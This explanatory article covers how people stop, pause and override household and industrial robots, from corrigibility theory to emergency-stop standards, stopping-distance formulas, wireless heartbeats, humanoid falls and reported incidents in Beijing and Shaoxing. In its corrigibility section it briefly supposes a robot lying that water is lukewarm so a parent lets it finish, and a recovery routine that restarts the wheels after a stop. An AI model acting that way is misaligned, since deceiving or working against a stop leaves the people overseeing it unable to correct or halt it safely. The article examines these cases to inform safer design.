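# Human oversight and shutdown of robots in everyday use

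## What is a robot supposed to do when a person steps in?

An embodied robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves physical parts under computer control. Examples include factory arms, legged robots, delivery robots, driverless cars and household machines that fetch and carry. People near such a machine sometimes need to change what it is doing mid-task. An intervention is any human act meant to do this, such as shouting a word, pressing a button or taking hold of the controls. Machine safety engineers work on the brakes, switches and circuits that bring equipment to rest. The theory of corrigible agents, a separate literature, deals with whether a capable artificial agent would let people stop it in the first place. Work in one field seldom cites the other, but both are needed to design a household robot that people can stop.

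### The pot of hot water

Suppose a home robot is carrying a pot of hot water from the stove to the sink when a child wanders into its path and a parent in the doorway calls "stop". The parent wants the child unhurt, but that doesn't settle what the robot should do with its wheels, its arm and the water. It could respond in at least four ways.

The robot could freeze, but if it halts abruptly, the water keeps moving and slops over the rim in the direction of travel, perhaps onto the child. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) presents a method for stopping an arm as quickly as possible without spilling, tested in simulation and on a Franka arm, a seven-jointed research robot. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for one trajectory. When the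 stopping calculation ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the calculation included the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The extra 0.14 seconds matters little if the child is two metres away, but it might matter at arm's length, since a robot moving at one metre a second can cover up to 14 centimetres in that time. The arm in this test also stood on a fixed base, and stopping is harder for a robot that has to brake its wheels or keep its balance as well.

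If someone cuts the power to a robot holding a full pot near a child, the robot could drop the pot beside the child. This happens if the gripper needs power to stay closed.

Putting the pot down keeps the water from spilling. However, the robot needs a clear surface out of the child's reach, and it keeps moving for some seconds after a person tells it to stop. The parent may think it is ignoring the command.

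The robot could also finish the trip, which might be the least risky movement left if the child is already behind it and the sink is half a metre ahead. But the parent may have called out because of something the cameras missed, such as a second child or a cord across the floor. In that case, the parent was trying to overrule the robot's own estimate of the risk.

When a task has to fail, Tsai and colleagues say the outcome to aim for is "safe non-completion", in which the water never reaches the sink and nobody is hurt. In their version, a robot is carrying a full container when a person steps into its path. Its first priority is to avoid the person and its second is to limit the spill, and they note that a gentler stop can achieve both only if it begins earlier. They also point out that cancelling a task doesn't undo what the robot has already done. The robot is still holding hot water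 and has to secure it before doing anything else. Their position paper relies on thought experiments, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Six things a person might want

"Stop" is one of several interventions, and in ordinary speech people use the word for most of them.

A stop ends the activity, and the person expects the robot to move only as much as it needs to reach a safe state, where it can remain without endangering anyone. Engineers further sort stops into categories by whether and when the power goes off. A pause suspends the activity, so a robot carrying a pot has to keep holding it and remember the task until someone tells it to continue. A person redirects a robot by giving it a different goal, such as "put it on the counter instead". A correction changes how the robot pursues the same goal, as when someone says "slower" or pushes the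 arm away from the table edge, and some corrections should still hold the next day. In a takeover, the person controls the robot's movements with a remote control or by guiding the arm, overriding the robot's own choices.

Permission to restart should be listed separately because restarting sets a stationary machine moving again, and a mistake can hurt someone who thought the danger was over. This permission is easy to leave out because restarting looks like the end of an intervention.

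### Oversight, interruptibility and corrigibility

Human oversight means that people watch a system, understand it well enough to judge it, and can intervene. The parent in the doorway meets all three conditions, but a parent asleep upstairs with a stop button on a phone meets only the last and so isn't overseeing the robot.

Interruptibility is one of ten principles for AI agents in a consensus document on AI safety that came out of a scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The document defines it to mean that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The document deals mostly with software agents, whose actions are often easier to reverse than a robot's. An operator can restore a deleted file from a copy but cannot put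 spilled water back in the pot, so stopping well the first time matters more for a robot.

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept shutdown and correction without undermining, evading or manipulating them. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, sets out four informal conditions for it, which apply fairly easily to a robot in the kitchen.

- The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
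- It does not manipulate or deceive the people in charge of it. A robot that reported the water as lukewarm so that the parent would let it finish would break this condition.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells someone. If the stop button's battery is flat, the household should hear about it from the robot.
- It preserves people's ability to correct or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. A robot that hands half the washing-up to a second robot must not hand it to one that nobody can stop.

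A system can be interruptible or corrigible without being both. An electric mixer with a switch on the cord is interruptible, but it has no dispositions and so can't be corrigible. A perfectly corrigible robot with a dead microphone and no button is not interruptible, because it can't receive the command. Soares and colleagues say that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. They see a problem only once an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or talking people out of pressing it.

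Their analysis also assumes that the programmers can already specify what a shutdown is, though they concede in a footnote that this is unrealistic because defining a safe shutdown is a hard problem in its own right. The assumption mostly works for a program on a server, but for a robot holding a pot of hot water, most of the difficulty is in defining a safe shutdown.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) loosens the conditions in a way that suits robots. He makes the required behaviour depend on the circumstances, because different shutdown behaviours may be desirable in different situations. He also drops the requirement, found in a well-known formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad is concerned with catastrophes, but the same point applies in a kitchen, where a robot that detects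 the handle slipping ought to call someone to stop it.

### The layers between a command and a motor

A modern robot often has five layers. At the top, a planner, usually a language model, breaks "take the pot to the sink" into steps such as grasp, lift, drive and pour. The next layer, the robot policy, is a learned model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A single model that handles sight, language and movement together is called a vision-language-action model. A motion controller then converts the movements into commands the joints can execute. In *HWAM* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, the policy produces a reference trajectory, and the controller adapts it using live readings from the body before the joint motors act on it. The controller in *HEX* (2026), another humanoid system, runs at a higher frequency than the policy and keeps the robot balanced as it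 moves.

The safety controller is a separate, simpler computer outside this chain. It is built to a stated failure rate and can stop the robot whatever the main software does. The motors and brakes come last in the chain.

Some robots are harder to divide into separate layers of control. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a humanoid model that turns a language command and readings of the robot's own body directly into low-level actions, which leaves fewer places for a person to step in. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, observes that the division is harder on a humanoid because the controller must keep the robot balanced while its legs, waist and arms move together. A person who redirects the robot's arm therefore also disturbs its balance.

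The same intervention can enter at different heights, and its route affects what the robot can do with it.

| Intervention | Where it usually enters | What that means for the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, by button | Safety controller | Quick, but a simple safety controller may have no information about the water |
| Stop, by voice | Planner or policy | The software could choose a gentle stop, provided it recognises the word in time |
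| Pause | Planner | The motion controller has to hold the pot level for as long as the pause lasts |
| Redirect | Planner | The robot needs a new route and a new place for the pot |
| Correct | Planner or policy for speech, motion controller for a push | A push on the arm may itself spill the water |
| Take over | Motion controller, with the person in place of planner and policy | The person steers while the machine still handles balance |
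| Permit restart | Safety controller, then planner | The planner needs a fresh look at the child and the pot before anything moves |

A shouted "stop" may not halt the robot as the parent expects. According to Tsai and colleagues, most vision-language-action models take in an observation and a task instruction, and this format gives no instruction protected authority over the others. If the shout goes straight to such a model, the model may treat "stop" as more text, with no guaranteed priority over "take the pot to the sink".

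### Six requirements

The parent's shout from the doorway can fail at several points before it stops the motors, and things can still go wrong after the robot stops. Each of these failures leads to a requirement.

1. The robot receives the command. An extractor fan can drown a shout and a wireless link can drop. Some part of the machine that has the power to act must register the intervention, which is why the duty to report a broken stop button matters even for robots far too simple to resist anybody.

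2. The command comes from someone entitled to give it. Soares and colleagues wrote of programmers, but a household robot answers to parents, guests and perhaps a technician far away. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, speaks more broadly of "authorized parties". Entitlement can also vary with the act. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, takes the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case: anyone may press it without permission, because the hazard is plain and a stop is generally safe, although a needless one can still injure riders. A home robot might likewise accept "stop" from anyone in the room, the child included, and accept "go to the bedroom" only from the people who live there. With hot water on board, though, the stop is less harmless than the escalator's.

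3. It takes effect in time. The delay that counts runs from the shout to a change in the physical motion. Tsai and colleagues include in it the time for perception and for the model's computation, the controller's update, and any actions to which the robot has already committed. The last item is easy to miss. Some policies generate movements in short batches, and unless the design allows for interruption, a batch already under way will play out after the command has arrived.

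4. It ends in a safe state. The right state depends on the robot, its load and its surroundings. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, start from the fact that a humanoid falls if someone simply cuts its power. Their emergency routine drives the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. That seems sensible for an empty-handed machine and alarming for one holding a pot. There are also moments in mid-stride when a standing stop is no longer within reach, so *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a decision at the instant of the command: whether the robot should still attempt to stop or should switch to a routine for falling.

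5. The robot does not work against the intervention. Deliberate resistance is the dramatic version, and researchers disagree about how likely it is; *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof of good behaviour in a simplified off-switch game. A duller version needs no motive. A recovery routine finds the wheels stationary and the sink still a metre away, classes this as a fault, and starts the wheels again. Tsai and colleagues assume throughout their paper that the parts of the robot that carry out tasks cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and in a real product someone has to make that assumption true.

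6. Restart is deliberate. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when operation may resume. In the kitchen the risk is a stale picture of the room. The robot's last record may show the pot in its gripper and a clear path to the sink, when the parent has since moved the pot to the floor and the child is sitting next to it. The return of power, or the release of a button, should not by itself set the arm in motion. Someone who has looked at the room should decide that.

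## What happens when someone presses the emergency stop?

On factory machines, a red button on a yellow background usually meets several of these requirements. An emergency stop is a function that a single human action starts and that overrides the machine's other functions. The international standard for it, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), covers almost every machine except hand-held ones and those where such a stop would not reduce the risk. A home robot with a button on its back could use most of this engineering, though some of it is poorly suited to a machine that walks or receives commands by radio.

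### From the button to the motor

ISO divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements. On a robot arm these are usually the button, the safety controller, and the drives and brakes at the joints.

An emergency stop button typically has two electrical contacts behind it, which stay closed while the robot works so that a small current flows through each. Pressing the button forces both contacts open and stops the current. Engineers use the loss of current as the stop signal so that a cut cable also stops the robot. If pressing the button sent a current instead, a broken wire would disable the button, and the household might find out only when a child ran in front of the robot.

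The duplicate contact guards against faults that would go unnoticed with a single circuit, such as a crushed cable that lets current bypass an open contact. The safety controller monitors both circuits, stops the robot if either opens, and blocks a reset if the two disagree. Not every machine needs the duplicate contact; the choice depends largely on how reliable the stop must be. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, part of the documentation for the company's safety controllers, covers both one-channel and two-channel wiring.

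The controller then signals the drives, the electronics that feed current to each motor. Many drives have a function called safe torque off, which blocks the switching pulses that a motor needs to produce force. This stops the motor from driving the joint but doesn't brake it, so a moving joint coasts and a raised arm sags. Many robot arms therefore have brakes that an electric current holds open. When the current stops, springs close the brakes without relying on software.

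The button stays down after the press. ISO requires the stop to remain in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and no start command may take effect before then. The reset must not start the machine, only allow someone to start it with a separate command.

Small choices in the controller can weaken this arrangement. Settings in Schneider Electric's emergency-stop software determine whether the robot needs a manual reset after someone releases the emergency-stop button, and the company leaves engineers to decide, based on their risk analysis, whether a separate start must follow. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, a reset takes effect when a person releases the reset button, so that a jammed button or a short circuit is less likely to complete a reset on its own. Schneider Electric's software resets when the button is pressed instead.

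The order of the human steps also matters. A catalogue summary of ISO 13850 says that instructions must include an inspection of the machine before the reset. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of the RBQ, a four-legged robot, to release the button, restore the robot's posture with the "Stance" command, and then find and remove the cause before operating it again, so the robot may already be standing when someone looks for the fault.

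### Where the power goes

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories by what happens to the power.

- A category 0 stop removes power from the motors at once. Brakes and friction do the rest, and nothing controls the path the arm takes as it slows.
- A category 1 stop slows the machine under control and removes the power once it is stationary.
- A category 2 stop slows the machine under control and leaves the power on, so the motors can hold a position.

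An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, which suits a pause or a robot that must keep hold of something, but powered motors can move again if a drive or the software fails. Engineers who use category 2 for safety add a monitor that cuts the power if a joint moves.

For the arm with the pot of water, only a category 1 stop leaves time for the gentler braking that Tsai and colleagues describe. Both categories of stop end with the power off, so a powered gripper could still drop the pot. ISO notes a similar problem in factories, where magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece by magnetism, may have to keep running during an emergency stop. The same exception seems appropriate for a gripper holding hot water.

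ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the effects. A parent stopping a household robot, for example, should not have to work out whether its gripper will open. The stop must end the dangerous movement without creating new hazards or requiring further action from anyone. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how hard to brake, which stop category to use and whether the machine needs a shutdown sequence. This is a reasonable demand for an arm that lifts the same gearbox all day, but the designer of a household robot can't know whether it will be holding a pot, a knife or a pet when someone presses the button.

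By default, an emergency stop button must stop the whole machine, but ISO allows exceptions where stopping all the linked machinery would create additional hazards. People must then be able to tell which part each button controls. A household with two robots that could both be stopped from buttons on the kitchen wall would also have to decide whether each button stops one robot or both.

Legged robots fit the categories only roughly. On the RBQ, the button on the rear puts all the joints into a state Rainbow Robotics calls High Damping, in which they resist outside forces but accept no movement commands. The robot may then settle to the floor. The Emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors. The legs don't lock afterwards, so the robot can still slide or roll on a slope.

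Boston Dynamics offers a similar choice for its four-legged robot Spot. Its *E-Stop Service* describes one stop level that cuts motor power immediately and another that has the robot try to stop and sit down before cutting power.

LimX Dynamics' *Oli EDU User Manual* (2026) gives a three-button combination for stopping the robot in unexpected conditions. Oli, a humanoid 165 centimetres tall that weighs about 55 kilograms, then enters a damping state in which, according to the company, it lowers itself gently to the ground. The handset also displays an emergency-stop status, so there may be another way to stop it. Even so, pressing three buttons together is a poor match for the "single human action" in ISO 13850, particularly for someone who has just been frightened.

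| Robot and command | What happens at the joints | Nearest stop category |
|---|---|---|
| RBQ, rear button (Rainbow Robotics) | They resist movement and ignore commands | No clear match |
| RBQ, app button (Rainbow Robotics) | All motors lose power | 0 |
| Spot, immediate cut (Boston Dynamics) | All motors lose power | 0 |
| Spot, settle and then cut (Boston Dynamics) | The robot tries to stop and sit, then the motors lose power | 1 |
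| Oli, three-button command (LimX Dynamics) | They enter a damping state and the robot sinks to the ground | No clear match |

The category column is a reading of the descriptions, not a certification by the makers.

### Stops that need no button

An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button. ISO therefore forbids designers to use it in place of guards and other safety functions.

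A protective stop is one that the robot's own safety system starts, for example when a laser scanner detects a person too close. The robot normally keeps its place in its program so that it can resume work. It has to stay stopped until restarting is safe, which a sensor may not be able to confirm. If a child could be crouching behind the kitchen counter, outside the scanner's view, somebody should look there before confirming the restart by hand.

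The three-position enabling switch is for people who have to work close to a robot that can move. A technician teaching an arm a new task may stand inside the fence that normally keeps people out, holding a control unit with this switch on it. The robot can't move while the switch is released. Holding the switch lightly in its middle position lets the robot move, usually at no more than 250 millimetres a second. Squeezing it hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it. The technician then has to let go completely before the switch will permit movement again.

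A separate control moves the arm, so the switch itself doesn't start any motion. Its advantage over a stop button is that it stops the robot without any action by the technician, for example if they faint or drop the control unit.

### How much room a stop needs

A protective stop has to begin while there is still enough space between the person and the robot. ISO published a formula for this space in 2016, in a technical specification for robots that work beside people, and it is now part of the ISO 10218 family of industrial robot standards:

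S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + allowances

S is the smallest gap at which the stop may begin. The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at speed v_r. T_r is the reaction time, from when the person comes too close until braking begins, and T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop. S_s is the distance the robot travels while braking. The allowances account for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.

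Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres to stop.

- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.96 metres.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it begins to brake.
- It covers another 0.25 metres while braking.

The total is 1.31 metres before allowances, and almost three-quarters of it comes from the person, who keeps walking until the robot is still. A slower robot stops sooner, so the person covers less ground. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the robot stops in 0.25 seconds over about 6 centimetres, and the gap shrinks to 0.67 metres. In the original example, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, so a person who needs a second to notice the danger and hit a button adds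 2.6 metres.

A legged robot may need far more room. Rainbow Robotics tells RBQ users to assume a stopping distance of up to about one metre on flat ground, four times the braking distance in the example, and longer on slopes or uneven floors. The company doesn't say what speed this figure applies to, so calculating the full separation distance requires assuming one. A robot that brakes steadily from 1.0 metre a second over a full metre takes two seconds to stop, and the formula gives a separation distance of 4.46 metres. At 2.0 metres a second, it would cover the same metre in one second, and the separation distance would be 2.96 metres. The slower robot needs more space because its weaker braking gives the person longer to walk into it. Both distances are large for a kitchen, though neither is a rating for the RBQ.

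LimX Dynamics gives a simpler instruction for Oli, which is to stay at least one metre away. Oli's top speed is 5 kilometres an hour, or about 1.4 metres a second. If Oli at that speed and a walking adult were one metre apart and heading straight for each other, they would meet in about a third of a second. The distance might be adequate for an operator who stands still and watches, but it would not protect someone who came round a corner.

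A collision at these speeds can hurt. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from a German research institute, describes a test in which a 35-kilogram Unitree G1 humanoid walked into a force gauge at about one metre a second. The average peak force varied with the part of the robot that made contact, reaching roughly 530 newtons. ISO 10218 puts the onset of pain at 220 newtons for the abdomen and 440 for the thigh and knee. Fraunhofer IPA expects that larger, heavier humanoids could also cause irreversible injuries.

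The formula also depends on sensors and brakes that perform as specified. In September 2025, Fraunhofer IPA found that humanoids lacked the certified safety functions that collaborative factory arms have. According to the institute, the parts of existing standards that are hard to apply to humanoids include worst-case stopping distance and the handling of a load during a stop. A designer can still calculate S for a humanoid, but has less reason to trust the inputs.

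### Stopping a robot by radio

A wired stop button also stops the machine if its wire breaks. A radio handset that only sends the word "stop" lacks this safeguard. If the battery is flat or the signal is blocked, the message never arrives, and the robot carries on as if nobody had pressed the button.

A robot with a wireless emergency stop should stop when it loses its link to the handset, because the operator can no longer order a stop. Engineers therefore have the handset send a regular message, known as a heartbeat, for as long as the robot may move, instead of sending a signal only to stop it. If the time since the last heartbeat exceeds a set limit, called the timeout, the robot stops by itself. The timer and the stopping routine have to run on board because nothing outside the robot can reach it once the link is lost.

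According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, every device on Spot's stop list must register and check in before the motors can have power, and must keep checking in afterwards. The robot turns off motor power if a device misses its deadline or checks in without permitting the robot to operate. Boston Dynamics encourages developers to have the robot settle first where possible, because an abrupt loss of power makes it drop. Formant's *Handle disconnections safely*, documentation for a remote-operation service, describes a heartbeat signal that lets a robot react to a lost session within milliseconds. The signal needs less than 0.004 megabits a second, so bandwidth is no reason to leave it out. The robot's developer still has to write the software that responds when the heartbeat stalls.

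Choosing the timeout is harder. It adds directly to the reaction time in the separation formula, so a half-second timeout in the example above raises the gap from 1.31 to 2.61 metres. A very short timeout makes the robot stop whenever the radio signal drops briefly. Those stops are a nuisance, and they carry some danger for legged robots. Rainbow Robotics warns that repeated unnecessary emergency stops can add risk through loss of controlled stability. A fast heartbeat with a gentle stop seems a better compromise than a long timeout with an abrupt stop.

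Some robots have good reason to keep moving when they lose their link. A robot inspecting a basement on its own may lose its signal at every corner, and stopping each time would leave it stranded. Since version 3.3 of Spot's software, Boston Dynamics has let developers operate the robot without the emergency-stop service. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer mechanism, in which developers set policies for what the robot does when it loses contact. Turning off the link-loss stop makes sense for a robot that can sense people and stop for them unaided, but if the robot depends on a person with a handset, doing so removes the protection that the handset was supposed to provide.

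A heartbeat signal shows that a device is switched on and within range, but a handset can keep sending it while lying on the floor. Confirming that someone is holding the handset requires something like an enabling switch, which must be held down.

A heartbeat alone also does not protect against wrong commands. In April 2026, a humanoid performing a dance at a university sports event in Xi'an unexpectedly hugged a student. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes this to interference from drone signals and reports no injuries. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so the cause is tentative. If interference was the cause, the robot would have needed a way to reject corrupted messages as well as notice missing ones.

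### The robot on the floor in Beijing

In August 2026, visitors to the World Robot Conference in Beijing filmed a humanoid robot thrashing on the exhibition floor. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*, the remote connection reportedly failed first, and the robot then fell onto its back and began moving its arms and legs violently. Several engineers tried to restrain it but seemed unable to switch it off immediately. Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* also reports that the robot kept moving its legs after its remote stopped working.

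The agreement between these accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on circulating video. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) credits a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* repeats the account of a lost connection but doesn't identify a manufacturer or mention an investigation. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), another AI-generated entry, mentions only "technical failures".

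So the public doesn't know whether the link failed. "The remote died" could mean a flat battery, radio interference, or a fault in the robot that made it ignore a working handset. If the link did fail, a heartbeat with a timeout should have ended the movement soon afterwards. Perhaps the robot had no such function, or it responded to a lost link by doing something other than stopping.

It is also unclear whether the robot had a physical emergency stop. Fraunhofer IPA recommends that everyone be able to reach some means of stopping a humanoid in an emergency. A button on the back, where the RBQ has one, would be hard to reach on a humanoid lying face up.

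An incident from February 2026 suggests one possible reason for the thrashing. A man who appeared to be operating a Unitree G1 tried to keep it from tipping over and ended up with a bleeding nose. Futurism quotes Eren Chen, who claims to work for the robot maker Booster Robotics, as blaming a learned routine that tries to stand the robot up by any means after a fall. A robot running such a routine while engineers held it down might thrash much like the one in Beijing. Nobody has confirmed Chen's explanation of the G1 incident or shown that it applies to the Beijing robot.

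### The kicked controller in Shaoxing

On 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, China, kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. According to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), the operator started the robot's program, and a few seconds later it moved rapidly towards him and kicked the controller. He dodged another movement, recovered the controller and backed away, and the robot finished with something like a martial arts bow. Khaama Press reports that the operator dodged before the robot kicked the controller, and that he regained control and was not injured.

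Accounts of the cause conflict. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor, without determining which. Khaama Press reports that neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause. ChinaTechNews's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the other accounts do not.

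The bow raises the possibility that the robot was working properly and running a fixed martial arts routine from start to finish, with the operator standing where the kick was due to land. That is a guess from the footage, but it needs fewer assumptions than the idea that the robot attacked the operator. adn Noticias notes that the video doesn't show the robot had any intention of its own.

Whatever the cause, the operator briefly lost the ability to stop the robot. A link-loss timeout might not have helped, since the controller could have kept transmitting as it flew through the air. An enabling switch that he had to hold would have signalled a stop as soon as the controller left his hand. It is unclear from these accounts whether the controller had such a switch, or whether anyone else was standing by with another stop button.

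## Why can switching a robot off be dangerous?

If the operator in Shaoxing had cut all power to the robot's motors mid-kick, the robot would probably have fallen over, perhaps onto him. Cutting the power works well on a factory arm because bolts hold its base to the floor and brakes hold its joints. A humanoid stands only on its feet and stays up only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

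### Why standing takes power

A table is statically stable, meaning that it stays upright without doing anything. Engineers draw an outline around all the points where an object touches the ground and call it the support polygon. An object at rest stays up as long as its centre of mass, the point where its weight effectively acts, is above that area. A humanoid's support polygon covers little more than its two feet and the gap between them, and it shrinks to a single foot during each step. The robot is dynamically stable instead. Its sensors measure its tilt, and its motors shift its weight or move a foot before it tilts too far.

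A humanoid robot can fall over when it is switched off even if its joints are locked, just as a statue of someone in mid-stride would fall without a plinth. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report the findings of a study group at IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards. They note that engineers conventionally treat a fixed arm as safe once its joints are braked and its power is off, but that a humanoid in the same condition may not be. They advise assuming that a locked pose is unstable.

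The group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models and found an average height of 163 centimetres and weight of 66 kilograms. Almost all had hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

The energy in a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. For a 65-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, that gives

65 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 570 joules.

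This is a slight overestimate, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still about 10 centimetres above it. Even so, the energy is about that of a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly six metres. The same robot walking at one metre a second has about 33 joules of kinetic energy. The smaller humanoid in Fraunhofer IPA's collision test had about 18 joules, and the test produced forces above the threshold for pain.

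The robot would hit a person standing next to it partway through its fall, before releasing all this energy. A toddler or a pet on the floor could take much more of it. If the robot toppled stiffly, like a uniform pole 1.63 metres tall, its head would hit the floor at nearly seven metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A robot whose knees buckle would fall differently, but Prather and Keller warn that it could still trap whatever is underneath.

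### Why a walking robot needs another step

A walking robot has to lose its forward motion before it can stand still. To work out how, engineers often treat it as a single weight on top of a very light leg, moving at a constant height h. When the weight is a horizontal distance d in front of the foot, it accelerates forwards at gd/h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so it speeds up more quickly the further forward it gets. When the weight is behind the foot, the same effect slows it down.

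The robot can therefore brake by putting a foot ahead of itself. If the foot is too close, the body passes over it and keeps falling forwards. If it is too far ahead, the body stops short and rocks back. In between is the capture point, where the body comes to rest directly above the foot. In this model, v² − (g/h)d² stays constant as the body moves, and it has to equal zero for the body to stop exactly over the foot. That means d = v√(h/g). Measured from the foot the robot is standing on, the capture point is at

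x + v√(h/g),

where x is how far the centre of mass is already ahead of that foot. With the centre of mass 0.9 metres up and directly over the foot, a robot walking at one metre a second has a capture point 0 + 1 × √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.30 metres, ahead. Its toes are unlikely to reach that far, so it has to take another step to stop. At half the speed the distance is 0.15 metres, and a robot with long feet might manage to stop where it is.

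The capture point also moves away while the foot is swinging. In this model, its distance from the point where the standing foot presses on the ground nearly doubles every 0.2 seconds. If the swinging foot takes 0.2 seconds to land, it has to land about 0.59 metres ahead. The robot can slow the capture point by pressing through its toes. If they can push from 10 centimetres ahead of the ankle, the step shortens to 0.49 metres. Without that help, a foot that takes 0.4 seconds to land would need a step of 1.13 metres. That is probably too long for legs of this size, so the robot would need several steps.

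This affects how much room people need. The step takes 0.2 seconds, and the body takes roughly another 0.9 seconds to settle over the foot after it lands, so the robot needs 1.1 seconds and about half a metre to stop. In the earlier separation example, this raises the required gap from 1.31 metres to about 2.5 metres. That figure includes no allowance for errors and assumes that the robot places its foot perfectly.

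Morisawa, Kajita and colleagues (2005), in *Emergency stop algorithm for walking humanoid robots*, describe a way for a robot to stop walking without falling. An emergency can happen at any point in a stride, so the robot has to work out its stopping motion on the spot. The method divides the stop into four phases, based on the role of the zero-moment point, roughly the point where the ground's push on the feet balances the robot's weight and motion. With one foot in the air, the robot calculates when and where to put it down from the foot's average speed and the position of the robot's centre of gravity. With both feet down, it takes into account how far its centre of gravity and the zero-moment point have to travel. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on HRP-2, a Japanese research humanoid. After stopping, the robot still needs its motors to stay standing.

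### Five ways to make a stop safer

One option is a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled stop before cutting the power. But a humanoid will fall when the power goes, even if it is standing still, so the controlled part of the stop has to continue until the robot is in a position it can hold without power. The robot therefore keeps moving after someone presses the button, possibly taking a step or two towards that person. It also needs working sensors, motors and balance software to do this, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop.

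Kneeling or sitting down lowers the robot and usually widens its base. If its centre of mass drops from 0.9 to 0.45 metres, a fall from there would release half as much energy, roughly 290 joules. But getting down takes time and floor space. A person can walk 1.6 metres in each second it takes, and a robot on a staircase or holding a pot of hot water may have nowhere suitable to kneel.

When a fall is unavoidable, the robot should stop trying to stand and prepare for the impact, for example by bending its knees to lower its body or by turning away from something fragile. The damping states on the RBQ and Oli are a simpler kind of designed collapse. Prather and Keller also suggest soft contact points, low centres of gravity and airbags, as well as overhead gantries in hazardous areas. But a designed collapse still puts a heavy machine on the floor, and if there are people on both sides, turning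 away from one may mean falling towards the other.

A designer can avoid most of the problem by giving the robot a wide base with at least three wheels, since a robot on two wheels side by side has to balance too. With three or more, it stays up when the power goes off, provided it isn't leaning too far or braking too hard. If the base extends 25 centimetres in front of a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the robot can slow down at up to 9.81 × 0.25/0.9, or about 2.7 metres per second squared, before it starts to tip. From one metre per second, it can stop in about 18 centimetres, far less than the walking robot needs. However, a wheeled base can't climb ordinary stairs, and it takes up more floor. For a home on one level, it seems the better choice unless a task really needs legs.

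The last option is to keep people out of range. Because a robot could topple any way, Prather and Keller describe a zone around it with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its speed and direction. When someone approaches the zone, the robot puts both feet on the ground and stays almost motionless, in a pose from which it would fall away from them if the power failed. They offer this as an illustration, not a recommended standard. For a robot of average height, the circle would cover more than eight square metres, about the size of a small kitchen. A warehouse can set aside that much floor, but a household robot that needs it couldn't get close enough to hand anyone anything.

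A robot could combine several of these. The study group's report includes a possible scale that ranks robots by the best response they can make to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

| Level | What the robot does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once | The robot falls in whatever direction it was leaning |
| 1 | Applies brakes to take energy out of its movement | It may topple with its joints locked |
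| 2 | Curls up to make itself smaller and cover dangerous surfaces, whatever is around it | It may curl up on top of someone's foot |
| 3 | Looks at its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe state | Its sensors or planning may be what failed |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a failure wouldn't endanger anyone nearby | It may be too restricted to do useful work |

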